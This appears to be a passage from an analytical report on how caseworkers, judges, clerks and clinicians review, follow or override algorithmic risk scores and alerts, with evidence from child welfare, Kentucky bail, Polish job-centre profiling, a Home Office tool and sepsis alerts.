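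Even with this advantage, the tool alone did no better than teams that could consult it. For realistic benefits of up to one standard deviation, the estimated harm was somewhat higher under the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. With larger benefits, the two were about equal. This is some evidence against leaving the decision to the tool, but it depends on the assumption of equal benefits. The calculation overstates the tool's performance if the high-scoring children whom teams screened out would have gained unusually little from a visit, perhaps because they had just had one, and understates it if they would have gained unusually much.

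Most agencies face the narrower choice of whether to require an investigation above a certain score. To examine this, Grimon and Mills looked at children with a score of 20 whom teams had screened out. These children's later harm index was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's average when teams did not have the tool, but only about 0.1 above it when they did. Apparently, teams that could see the score were already finding most of the high-scoring children in danger, so a mandatory rule would add little.

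The two groups differed by 0.46 standard deviations (p = 0.070), which is an imprecise estimate. The argument also assumes that the harm seen among screened-out children indicates how much harm another investigation could have prevented, and hospital records miss much abuse and neglect. The analysis therefore suggests that compulsory investigation would bring little benefit for its cost, but it does not show that children would have come to more harm. It gives more support to compulsory investigation where staff have no score to consult, although an agency would still have to calculate the scores to apply such a rule.

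Removing supervisors' power to override the flag in Allegheny would also have added work. If the tool flagged 29.3% of the 47,746 child records in Cheng and colleagues' comparison, and supervisors screened out 21.0% of those:

47,746 × 0.293 × 0.210 ≈ 2,900

That is about 10% more than the 27,553 records staff screened in over the same period. If the agency had no spare investigators, it would have had to drop a similar number of other cases, including some in which the caller described an immediate danger that the score could not reflect.

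### Smaller effects in two other counties

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial. The county introduced its tool in December 2021, but because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. This let the researchers compare similar decisions made with and without the tool. As in Colorado, the agency encouraged staff to consult the score but did not require them to.

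The study drew on about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each representing one child in one referral. Haim and Vaithianathan found that access to the tool slightly reduced investigations of lower-risk children and moved some cases to a less intrusive assessment. It did not increase investigations of high-risk children. In the main regression with the most controls, use of the tool was associated with screen-in rates about nine percentage points lower for low-risk and medium-risk referrals and two to four points lower for the rest.

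These estimates are weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The main regressions use only 6,845 observations. The abstract describes comparing the morning-afternoon difference before and after the launch, but Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge in their limitations that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. In a simple comparison, teams screened in more often when they used the tool (46%) than when they did not (39%), the opposite of the regression result. The sessions handled somewhat different kinds of report, and supervisors could choose whether to consult the score, so the tool may not explain these differences.

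The effects faded over time even though more teams used the tool. Staff may have learned what the tool could teach them, or they may have kept opening it while paying less attention. Haim and Vaithianathan see a dilemma, since a voluntary score may end up making no difference but a stronger effect may require a rule. They suggest that agencies could make investigation the default for high scores and ask teams to explain overrides, much as Allegheny does. They argue that the score predicts removal to foster care better than the teams' decisions do. But the tool is designed to predict removal, whereas teams must decide whether the new allegation justifies an investigation. The Colorado trial suggests that teams can use a score well without their decisions matching it more closely.

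In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado, covering 207 referrals. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score from 1 to 20. Those teams had instructions to discuss the family first, then look at the score and take it into account.

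The teams followed the procedure, but Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had planned to screen out a report of physical abuse with little evidence, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team had planned to screen out a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team asked the colleagues handling that referral to look into the new concerns as well. Across the referrals, the score was not significantly related to the decision.

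When the score matched the team's view, staff took it as confirmation and moved on. They found scores in the middle of the range unhelpful; one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". They questioned the score only when it contradicted them, and then they usually explained why it must be wrong. Some of these explanations were sound, since the tool had no information about the current report. Others were guesses about how the tool worked, and some staff admitted that they had not read the training materials.

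The Douglas County teams examined each family before they looked at the score, so their review was not quite box-ticking. Still, it shows that staff can complete a required review of a prediction with almost no effect on their decisions. The order of the steps may be part of the reason. In the Colorado trial, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before they deliberated, so it could influence what they discussed. In Douglas County, teams had already formed a view when they saw it. That order protects independent judgement but gives the score less chance to improve it. The comparison is only suggestive, since the counties differed in other ways and the transcript study did not follow the children's health. The recordings also date from soon after the tool was introduced, when staff were still getting used to it.

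### Time spent on each referral

The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12.15 minutes on each referral, with a range of one to 40 minutes. They spent about three minutes reviewing past records, four and a half reading the new report and just under three on their first discussion. That left less than two minutes for everything else, including looking at the score when they had one.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran the larger trial in Douglas County from which these recordings came. Grimon and Mills report that access to the tool slightly reduced discussion time in that trial. The trial could not detect effects on children's later outcomes because of disruption from COVID-19 and the way it assigned teams. In their own trial, Grimon and Mills found no significant change in the length of discussions. Neither result suggests that looking at a score adds or saves much work.

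The group review itself takes more staff time. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers had one hour to discuss as many as four referrals. At 15 minutes each, a full team spent an hour of combined staff time on every referral, with or without a score. On busy days, the supervisor decided any remaining referrals alone, so a long discussion of one family could mean that another family got no group review.

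## Courts and offices where staff must justify disagreeing with a score

Kentucky judges, Polish employment clerks and Home Office immigration caseworkers have all used tools that let them agree by clicking a button or doing nothing, but required them to explain any disagreement. Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing for Allegheny County's supervisors when they override a flag, and for doctors whose hospitals require a typed reason before they dismiss a drug alert.

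A small sum shows how this can tilt a busy worker towards agreement. Suppose a caseworker thinks a recommendation is 60% likely to be wrong. Both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, and the caseworker would willingly spend 20 minutes to prevent one. An override has a 60% chance of preventing a mistake and a 40% chance of causing one:

expected benefit of overriding = (0.60 − 0.40) × 20 minutes = 4 minutes

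If the explanation takes five minutes, an override is worthwhile only when the caseworker is at least 62.5% sure that the tool is wrong. The caseworker will therefore accept some recommendations that he or she believes are probably wrong. When a backlog makes every minute twice as valuable, the threshold rises to 75%.

Fear of blame can have the same effect. If a mistaken override brings the caseworker twice as much trouble as a mistaken acceptance, the caseworker must be at least 67% sure the score is wrong before overriding it is worthwhile, even if the explanation takes no time.

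Defenders of these rules can argue that having to explain an override deters careless ones. The calculation partly supports them, since staff give up the overrides they were least sure about. But the effect on accuracy depends on how good their judgement is. In cases where staff feel 60% sure, each override they give up makes decisions slightly worse if they are right 60% of the time, but better if they are right only 40% of the time.

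### Kentucky's default for bail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home before trial and on what terms, which may include paying bail to leave jail. Since 1976, Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants' risk, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how the process worked in 2011. A court employee, known as a pretrial officer, interviewed the defendant and added up points for facts such as a missed court date, a pending case or the lack of a verified local address. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of the defendant arriving at the jail, the officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level, but not the points behind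 it.

A Kentucky law that took effect on 8 June 2011 made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011) says the court "shall" release a low-risk defendant on a promise to return, or on a bond that the defendant pays only after breaking that promise. Moderate-risk defendants get the same terms, but the court must also consider conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug tests. That section does not mention a risk score, but the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to the criminal justice system* (2012) added that the court must consider the pretrial risk assessment. Albright treats considering the assessment as mandatory from June 2011, when the officer and judge had to start discussing the risk level on every call.

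Judges had to give written reasons in fewer cases than the default covered. The 2011 section credited most defendants who stayed in jail with $100 a day towards their bail, so someone with bail of $500 would earn release after five days. A judge who refused this credit because the defendant might flee or was dangerous had to explain the refusal in a written order. Another section, *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense*, required a written order when a judge refused to release certain drug defendants who would probably receive probation if convicted.

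For most other defendants, Albright reports, a judge could override the default by saying a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk". This takes a few seconds, but someone who later read only those words could not tell whether the judge had a strong reason or a weak one. The Intercept (2020) describes a man whom police arrested for burglary at the house where he lived, after what he called a domestic dispute. The authorities considered him a flight risk because he came from Louisville, about an hour's drive away.

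### Release rates after the law

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median judge overrode the default about two thirds of the time. The release rate rose by 4 percentage points, but could have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the default.

In an earlier study of her own, Stevenson compared trends in bail decisions before and after June 2011. She found that judges changed their bail decisions considerably at first but later drifted back towards their old habits. Missed court dates and arrests before trial also rose. In this kind of comparison, the effects of other changes can look like effects of the score, and the law was about 150 pages long and changed more than the use of scores. For example, it directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which changed the mix of people who came before a judge.

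Albright removed the offences affected by that change and made a different comparison, using defendants with 14 or more points as a control group because the default applied only to those with fewer. The data covered about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, during which the formula stayed the same. After the law, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points more for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones. The starting rate was 31%, so this was an increase of about half.

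The 15-point rise in one study and the 4-point rise in the other may be consistent, because they measure different outcomes. Albright measured whether judges set money bail, while the 4-point figure measures whether defendants were released from jail. Many defendants can pay their bail, so they would have been released under either decision. The result also depends on the period studied, since Stevenson found that the change faded.

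### Was it the score or the recommendation?

Judges could already hear the risk level before June 2011, so Albright tested whether the recommendation had an effect of its own by comparing defendants with 13 points, who qualified for the default, with defendants with 14, who did not. The two groups had almost the same predicted risk.

After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release defendants without money bail if they scored just below the line rather than just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because defendants just below the line were labeled "moderate" rather than "high" and fewer of them had a previous felony conviction. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 percentage points. Of defendants who scored 14, 16% were released without money bail, so the recommendation appears to have raised the rate by about 40%.

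That figure could be slightly too high, since some judges may not have asked about the risk level until the law required it. Albright used the line between low and moderate risk to check. The label changed there too, but the recommendation did not. The effect of the label before the law was about 80% of its effect afterwards, which suggests that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. If the label accounted for the whole of the earlier gap at the 14-point line, its full effect would have been:

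6.5 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 8.1 points

The recommendation's effect would then be 4.6 points (12.7 − 8.1), an increase of nearly 30%. Albright therefore gives a range of 30% to 40% for these borderline cases.

Another check covered people arrested for a minor offence who had no risk points. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them as well, although judges had little need of a formula to see that they were low risk. This implies that the recommendation must have influenced judges in some way besides informing them about risk.

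Albright's explanation is blame. In a simple model, a judge sets money bail when:

chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance of detention × cost of detention

Misconduct here means missing court or getting arrested again. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20% and the judge would face 10 units of blame if it happened. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the person in jail, which counts as 3 units of harm. The expected blame is 2 units and the expected harm is 1.5, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can say that the law recommended release, the blame might fall to 7 units. The expected blame is then 1.4 units, and the judge releases the person without learning anything new about the risk.

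The results fit this account, but they also fit others. In June 2011, Kentucky judges received a recommendation, a legal default and a duty to give a reason for departing from it, all for the same defendants. None of the three applied to high-risk defendants. Judges may have released more people because they feared blame less, because they respected the law, or because agreeing was slightly easier. Albright's comparison cannot separate these explanations, so it does not show how much the duty to give reasons contributed.

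Kentucky achieved a far larger change later, when its Administrative Release programme let pretrial officers release certain low-level defendants without calling a judge. Albright (2025) found that release without money bail or an unsecured bond rose by 50 percentage points among eligible defendants, more than tripling the earlier rate. These defendants were a lower-risk group than those in the 2011 comparison, which accounts for some of the difference.

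### Overrides by race

The default was the same for every defendant with a given score, but judges did not apply it equally. In an earlier version of the 2011 study, Albright (2024) repeated the comparison separately for white and Black defendants. The law raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, white and Black defendants with low or moderate scores had received similar treatment. Afterwards, the white defendants were 10 points more likely than the Black defendants to avoid money bail.

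Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average, but this explains only part of the racial gap in money bail. If judges had followed the default every time, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points more likely than white defendants to be given money bail. The actual gap across all scores was 9.3 percentage points.

Most of the racial difference in the law's effect arose because some judges overrode the default more often than others. Kentucky elects its judges by area, and in more than half of its counties fewer than 5% of defendants are Black. When Albright's analysis accounted for differences in how individual judges responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with more Black defendants followed the default less often for defendants of all races. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage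 points higher increased release without money bail by about 4.1 percentage points less.

The racial gap could therefore grow across the state even if each judge treated their own Black and white defendants alike. A reviewer reading one judge's reasons would probably miss this, so the state would have to compare override rates between judges to see it. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff overrides made the racial gap smaller than it would have been with the tool alone, so overrides can either widen or narrow the gap.

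### Whether judges' overrides are any good

The Kentucky results don't show whether judges were right to override the default. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines this question elsewhere. Its data are pretrial decisions by judges in one US city, starting in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

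They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges would have done about as well by choosing at random which recommendations to reject.

Selective labels make it difficult to compare judges with the algorithm. If the algorithm would have released a defendant whom the judge kept in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed court. Angelova and colleagues addressed this problem by using cases that were assigned to judges roughly at random. Each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, so differences in their results reflect differences in their decisions.

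Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes because some judges release many more people than others. Suppose that judges who release 70% of defendants with scores below some cut-off see misconduct by 14% of those they release. The figure is 16% for judges who release 80% and 18% for judges who release 90%. Extending this trend to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 20% misconduct if the algorithm released everyone below the cut-off.

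The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. This is fairer than comparing raw misconduct rates, because it doesn't count a judge as less accurate just for jailing fewer people than the algorithm recommends.

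The method assumes that the line continues in the same way beyond the most lenient judges. It also measures every decision by the misconduct that the tool was designed to predict, though judges may have other aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied risk scores in sentencing for serious crimes in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones, but the study found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. This was partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, who often had high scores. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so a judge may override a score without disputing the prediction.

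Aims like these probably cannot explain all of the poor results in the bail study. Albright notes that the study also found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. That is hard to defend as a considered policy, since the earlier arrest has no bearing on the next defendant.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Because of this minority, a requirement to give reasons would prevent more errors if it reduced only the weaker judges' overrides, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten judges each make 100 overrides a year. Nine of them each cause five more errors than they prevent, and the tenth prevents 30 more than he or she causes, so together they add 15 errors. Halving everyone's overrides would avoid seven or eight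 errors a year, while persuading only the nine weaker judges to stop overriding would avoid 45.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with results more favourable to judges. The trial compared cases in which the court received a pretrial risk score with cases in which it did not. Providing the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing human judgement with the score would have made them less accurate. The two studies are compatible if skill varies between courts as much as it varied between judges in the other study. Together they suggest that an agency should measure how good its own staff's overrides are before it decides whether to discourage them.

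### Do reasons deter careless overrides?

If most overrides are no better than random, a rule that discourages them might well improve accuracy. Kentucky's experience suggests that a weak requirement does not discourage many overrides. Judges there could justify an override in a few words, and the median judge still rejected about two thirds of the recommendations. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, found that people who work in pretrial courts have mixed views of the scores and use them unevenly.

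A more demanding rule might have stronger effects without necessarily improving judges' decisions. Elections provide a rough test, because they make unpopular mistakes have worse consequences for judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct rates changed little throughout.

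Giving a supervisor a written reason in private may prompt more thought and less fear than public scrutiny does. Still, the election result shows that people can follow a tool more closely under pressure without making better decisions. The pressure also pushes judges only toward detention, because a judge who releases someone dangerous may read about it in a newspaper, while one who jails a harmless person is unlikely to hear about it.

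An agency could make better use of the reasons staff give for overrides by checking them against outcomes. For example, it could tell staff if it found that overrides marked "flight risk" were no better than chance but those citing a new job or a stable home were usually right. Kentucky's spoken phrases would support little analysis of this kind, and Albright's court data do not record what the judge and the officer discussed.

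### Profiles of unemployed people in Poland

Polish employment offices had the opposite problem, since their staff hardly ever disagreed with the tool. In 2014 the offices began to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A computer calculated each person's profile from registration details and interview answers, and the profile determined what help the person could receive. People in the first profile, whom the system rated closest to finding work, mainly got job offers. Those in the second had the widest choice of training and subsidies. Those in the third, rated furthest from work, had access to very little of this help.

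Clerks could change a profile in justified cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group in Warsaw, reported in 2015 that they did so for 0.58% of people. The foundation suggested that clerks lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and trusted the tool to be objective.

A low override rate does not prove box-ticking, but it does limit how many errors the clerks could have caught:

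share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

| If the tool put this share of people in the wrong profile | Clerks caught at most |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | all of the errors |
| 5% | 12% of the errors |
| 20% | 3% of the errors |

These are upper limits, since they assume that every change was correct. The first row seems very unlikely, because it would mean that the tool used a short interview and a few registration details to place 199 people in 200 correctly, even though a person's chances of finding work are uncertain. The low rate is therefore fairly strong evidence that clerks left many errors in place. The same rate would be much weaker evidence of missed errors if the tool were reading clearly printed account numbers.

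The exact error rate is hard to establish because nobody knows which profile would have helped a given person most. As with the Home Office's tagging tool, the figure may also leave out corrections that clerks made before the computer produced a result, such as by interpreting an interview answer generously.

Panoptykon's three explanations call for different remedies. Clerks who lack time need fewer cases or a quicker form, while clerks who fear their supervisors need a promise that they won't be punished for disagreeing. If clerks trust the tool too much, the office could show them how often it is wrong. The office cannot tell from the override rate alone which remedy would help.

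The government abolished the profiling in 2019 for a different reason. In June 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled that parliament should have set out in a statute which personal data the offices could use, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation.

### The Home Office tool for immigration cases

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends which case a caseworker should consider next, or what step to take. Caseworkers need to give a reason only when they reject a recommendation. *The Guardian* reported in November 2024 that they had to write an explanation as well as choose from the form's menu.

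Campaigners told the newspaper that this would encourage officials to rubber-stamp the tool's recommendations. The Home Office replied that IPIC was a rules-based tool for organising work and that a caseworker reviewed each recommendation on its merits. IPIC was still in use when Privacy International complained to the ICO in 2025.

A low rejection rate would not settle this dispute. IPIC's recommendations may be less prone to error than the Polish profiles, because many of IPIC's concern the order of work rather than a person's prospects. To apply the limit used above, the Home Office would need to estimate the error rate by having a random sample of cases checked independently. If staff rejected 2% of recommendations, careful review would be plausible with an error rate of 2%, but with an error rate of 10%, staff could have caught at most a fifth of the errors.

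Much of the appeal of requiring reasons only when staff disagree with a score is that it takes little time. Suppose staff handle 1,000 recommendations and reject 30, and each explanation takes five minutes. Explaining only the rejections takes two and a half hours. Requiring a reason for every decision would stop disagreement from taking more work than agreement, but it would take about 83 hours, and staff might soon start pasting in the same sentence. Limiting each reason to one minute would cut the total to about 17 hours, though a reason that short may be no more informative than "flight risk".

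The department could instead ask for explanations of all 30 rejections and of 50 acceptances that it picks at random after the caseworker has decided. This would take less than seven hours. It would hardly change the incentive to accept recommendations, because explanations would take an average of about 15 seconds per acceptance and still take five minutes per rejection. But it would give the developers their first information about why staff accept recommendations, and it would show supervisors which caseworkers could explain a decision they had just made.

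## Sepsis alerts that ask clinicians to confirm or dismiss

In sepsis, an infection and the body's reaction to it damage the organs. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner* (2022) reports about 1.7 million adult cases and more than 250,000 deaths a year in the United States. Early antibiotics improve a patient's chances, but no single test reliably identifies sepsis, and signs such as fast breathing and low blood pressure have many other causes. Many hospitals therefore use software that checks patients' records and alerts staff to possible cases.

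Some of these systems also ask a clinician whether the patient has sepsis. Hospitals can later compare the answer with what happened to the patient, which courts and child protection agencies often cannot do.

### From alert to answer at Johns Hopkins

Five Johns Hopkins hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington, D.C. introduced the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine learning tool that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results, notes and medical history. Before each launch, the developers set the alert threshold so that the tool would have caught 80% of that hospital's past sepsis cases. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that at the first hospital, after early feedback from clinicians, the tool waited for a sign of organ trouble before raising an alert, so that doctors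 had something to verify.

The alert was an icon in the clinician's patient list, with no pop-up or pager message. Clicking it opened a page showing the measurements behind the score, with stars beside the most important ones. The clinician could then confirm that the patient had sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrived. A nurse could check the patient first and pass the alert on. The clinician could also order treatments from a list on the same page.

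TREWS prompted clinicians for an answer but did not require one. They could ignore the icon or treat the patient without recording an answer.

Even so, clinicians answered most of the alerts. Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters (visits to an emergency department or stays in hospital) and flagged 31,591. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians evaluated 89% of these alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. They note that most comparable systems get responses to 6% to 45% of alerts unless a hospital assigns dedicated staff. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that in 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts from Epic, a maker of hospital record software.

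Interviews with 13 doctors and seven nurses at the first hospital suggest why TREWS did better. The hospital's previous alert used simple rules, and one doctor called it "irritating" because it kept prompting for the same blood test even after the doctor had indicated the patient did not have sepsis. Clinicians had also helped adjust TREWS, and many used it because a colleague or department head had recommended it. The interviewees were all users at one hospital, so their enthusiasm may not be typical.

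### Comparing the answers with the records

The Johns Hopkins researchers later applied a fixed definition of sepsis to the complete records. Clinicians had confirmed sepsis in 5,388, or 71%, of the evaluated patients who met that definition. The other figures were calculated by subtraction, and those marked "about" are approximate because the 71% is rounded.

| Clinician's answer | Sepsis by the later definition | Not sepsis by the later definition | Total |
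|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |
| Total | about 7,590 | about 20,650 | 28,243 |

The tool's precision depends on which judgement counts as the truth:

precision by feedback = 10,644 ÷ 28,243 ≈ 38%

precision by records = 7,590 ÷ 28,243 ≈ 27%

This gap understates the disagreement because differences in opposite directions partly cancel out in the totals. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 5,256 patients who did not meet the definition and dismissed it in about 2,200 who did. Their answers therefore differed from the records for roughly 7,450 patients, more than a quarter of those evaluated.

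The answers were still informative. About half of the patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed had sepsis by the later definition, compared with one in eight of those whose alerts they dismissed. Random clicking would not have produced that difference. About seven dismissals were correct for every wrong one. By the calculation used earlier for overrides, dismissing these alerts was better than treating every flagged patient unless missing a case did more than seven times as much harm as treating someone without sepsis. Missing a case might do that much harm, because sepsis is so dangerous, but a clinician who dismissed an alert could still treat the patient later.

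Clinicians also give no feedback on patients whom TREWS never flags. The tool missed 1,772 of 9,805 encounters with sepsis, for a sensitivity of 82%. Clinicians did not evaluate the alert in roughly 450 more and dismissed it in others, so only 55% of all sepsis cases had a confirmed alert.

### Whether the clinicians or the definition were wrong

Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers defined sepsis. They acknowledge that experts do not agree on how to identify it from past records, and that some patients who met their definition may have had similar conditions instead.

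TREWS prompted clinicians to judge whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, while the researchers could use the whole record. A clinician who dismissed an alert at noon may have been right even if the patient developed sepsis that evening.

The definition could also make clinicians look more accurate than they were. It required organ dysfunction and medical orders suggesting that staff suspected an infection, within 48 hours of each other. Clinicians who confirmed an alert would probably place such orders, which would help the patient meet the definition. If they wrongly dismissed an alert, they might order nothing, and the patient might never count as a missed case.

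To study wrong dismissals, the researchers narrowed the analysis to patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert, whose clinician answered within three hours, and who later had a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days in a row. Clinicians had dismissed the alert for 712 of these 2,463 patients, or 29%, the same share as before. Hospital staff later treated these patients for what looked like a serious infection, so a loose definition of sepsis probably cannot explain most of the dismissals. Some dismissals may still have been correct at the time.

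Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients who were younger, lacked the typical symptoms or were severely ill overall. Alerts may be most useful in these cases because the diagnosis is less obvious. If the developers updated the tool as though every answer were correct, it could become worse at detecting sepsis in these patients.

There is less evidence about the 5,256 confirmed patients who did not meet the definition. Clinicians may have confirmed doubtful cases because they feared missing sepsis more than giving unnecessary antibiotics. The researchers had no measure of overtreatment. Doctors could settle some of these cases by reading a random sample of the records without seeing the original answers.

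Such checks could also help clinicians. Some told Henry and colleagues that they would be more willing to act on an alert before symptoms appeared if they had seen patients develop sepsis after someone dismissed an alert. A hospital could send clinicians the later diagnoses of patients whose alerts they had dismissed, so that they could learn about their mistakes.

### Busy wards and late shifts

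Among patients with sepsis, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. This is consistent with alert fatigue, though staff on a busy unit may instead have had less time. A high number of new admissions had no significant association with evaluation.

Clinicians were more likely to answer promptly if they worked in the emergency department or had recently answered another alert. Each factor was associated with an increase of about 22% in the probability of a timely answer.

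Clinicians on evening and night shifts also dismissed more alerts for patients who had sepsis, even after the researchers allowed for differences in symptoms. The researchers suggest that, under a heavy workload, dismissing an alert may have seemed quicker than evaluating the patient and completing the paperwork. Agreeing with the tool was easier for the Home Office caseworkers and Kentucky judges, but disagreeing was probably easier with TREWS because confirming an alert meant starting treatment. To predict whether busy reviewers will tend to agree or disagree, an agency should therefore consider the work that follows each answer as well as the number of clicks.

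TREWS issued a modest number of alerts, averaging about 13 per hospital for each day it was active. The researchers did not report how long an evaluation took, but at five minutes each, 13 evaluations would take a little over an hour of staff time per hospital each day. About one flagged patient in four had sepsis, so the reviews would take about 20 minutes per true case.

A more demanding response can take much more staff time. An earlier system at the University of Pennsylvania required the clinician covering the patient (usually an intern), the bedside nurse and a rapid response coordinator to assess each flagged patient at the bedside within 30 minutes. The coordinator then had to record whether all three had come, what had probably caused the alert and whether they had changed the patient's care. If each person spent ten minutes, 13 alerts a day would take six and a half hours of staff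 time.

### Did confirmation save lives?

Patients with sepsis were more likely to survive when a clinician confirmed the alert quickly. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a study of the alert tool TREWS that monitored 590,736 patients. The study analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did, after adjustment for differences between patients.

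Faster treatment could explain this. In the adoption study, when clinicians promptly confirmed an alert, the patient's first antibiotic order came a median of 1.85 hours sooner than when they dismissed the alert or did not evaluate it in time. But a clinician who confirms an alert already believes that the patient has sepsis and might have ordered antibiotics just as soon without the tool.

Confirmation may also mark easier cases. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and a 12% risk of death, while 400 have unusual symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the unusual ones, and confirmation does nothing to help anyone:

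deaths among confirmed patients = (480 × 0.12 + 160 × 0.20) ÷ 640 = 14.0%

deaths among the others = (120 × 0.12 + 240 × 0.20) ÷ 360 ≈ 17.3%

In this example, the confirmed patients' mortality rate is 3.3 percentage points lower only because of which patients were confirmed. The real study adjusted for recorded differences such as severity, so any such selection would have to come from factors missing from the data, such as how ill the patient looked or how busy the ward was that night. That is possible, but the example does not show that it happened.

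The study also compared different responses to an alert, not patients with and without alerts. It therefore cannot show how many lives TREWS saved, or whether asking clinicians to confirm or dismiss alerts helped save them.

Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the result. Suchi Saria, who led the work, founded and partly owns Bayesian Health, the company that licenses the technology. She, Katharine Henry and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to income from the licence, and the university also has a stake in the company. The researchers disclosed these ties, which do not make their figures wrong. But a randomised trial by independent researchers could far better test Saria's claim to Johns Hopkins Medicine that "we're seeing lives saved".

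### Randomised trials of simpler alerts

The largest randomised test is the SCREEN trial, in five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021) set out the plan for it in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. The alert gave one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness, and went off when a patient scored at least two points within 12 hours.

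This system's alerts were harder to ignore than those from TREWS. The bedside nurse got a pop-up with instructions to notify the medical team and document that a physician had received the message. Physicians got a pop-up where they could record whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. Answering "yes" switched off the alert for 24 hours, and "no" switched it off for 12. A physician could also choose "remind me later" or "I am not from the primary team", but the pop-up then reappeared the next time a physician opened the file. Managers received reports every two weeks on how many alerts staff had answered.

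The hospitals first ran the alert invisibly on every ward. They then made it visible on a few more wards at a time, in random order, until it was visible on all of them. Critical Care Reviews, a website that summarises medical trials, reports results for 60,055 ward admissions between October 2019 and July 2021. On wards with visible alerts, physicians acknowledged them for 72% of flagged patients and nurses for 73%. Both figures are lower than the 89% at Johns Hopkins, where answering was optional. The hospitals and measures differ too much for a close comparison, but requiring a response evidently does not guarantee a higher response rate.

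| Result | Visible alerts | Hidden alerts | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (risk) |
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest or similar collapse | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (odds) |
| Started kidney replacement treatment, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (odds) |
| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (odds) |

The raw death rates were almost the same, but the adjusted risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. The researchers adjusted the results because more wards had visible alerts later in the trial, when the patients were different. On admission, 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the other group. The finding therefore depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the alert from changes during the pandemic.

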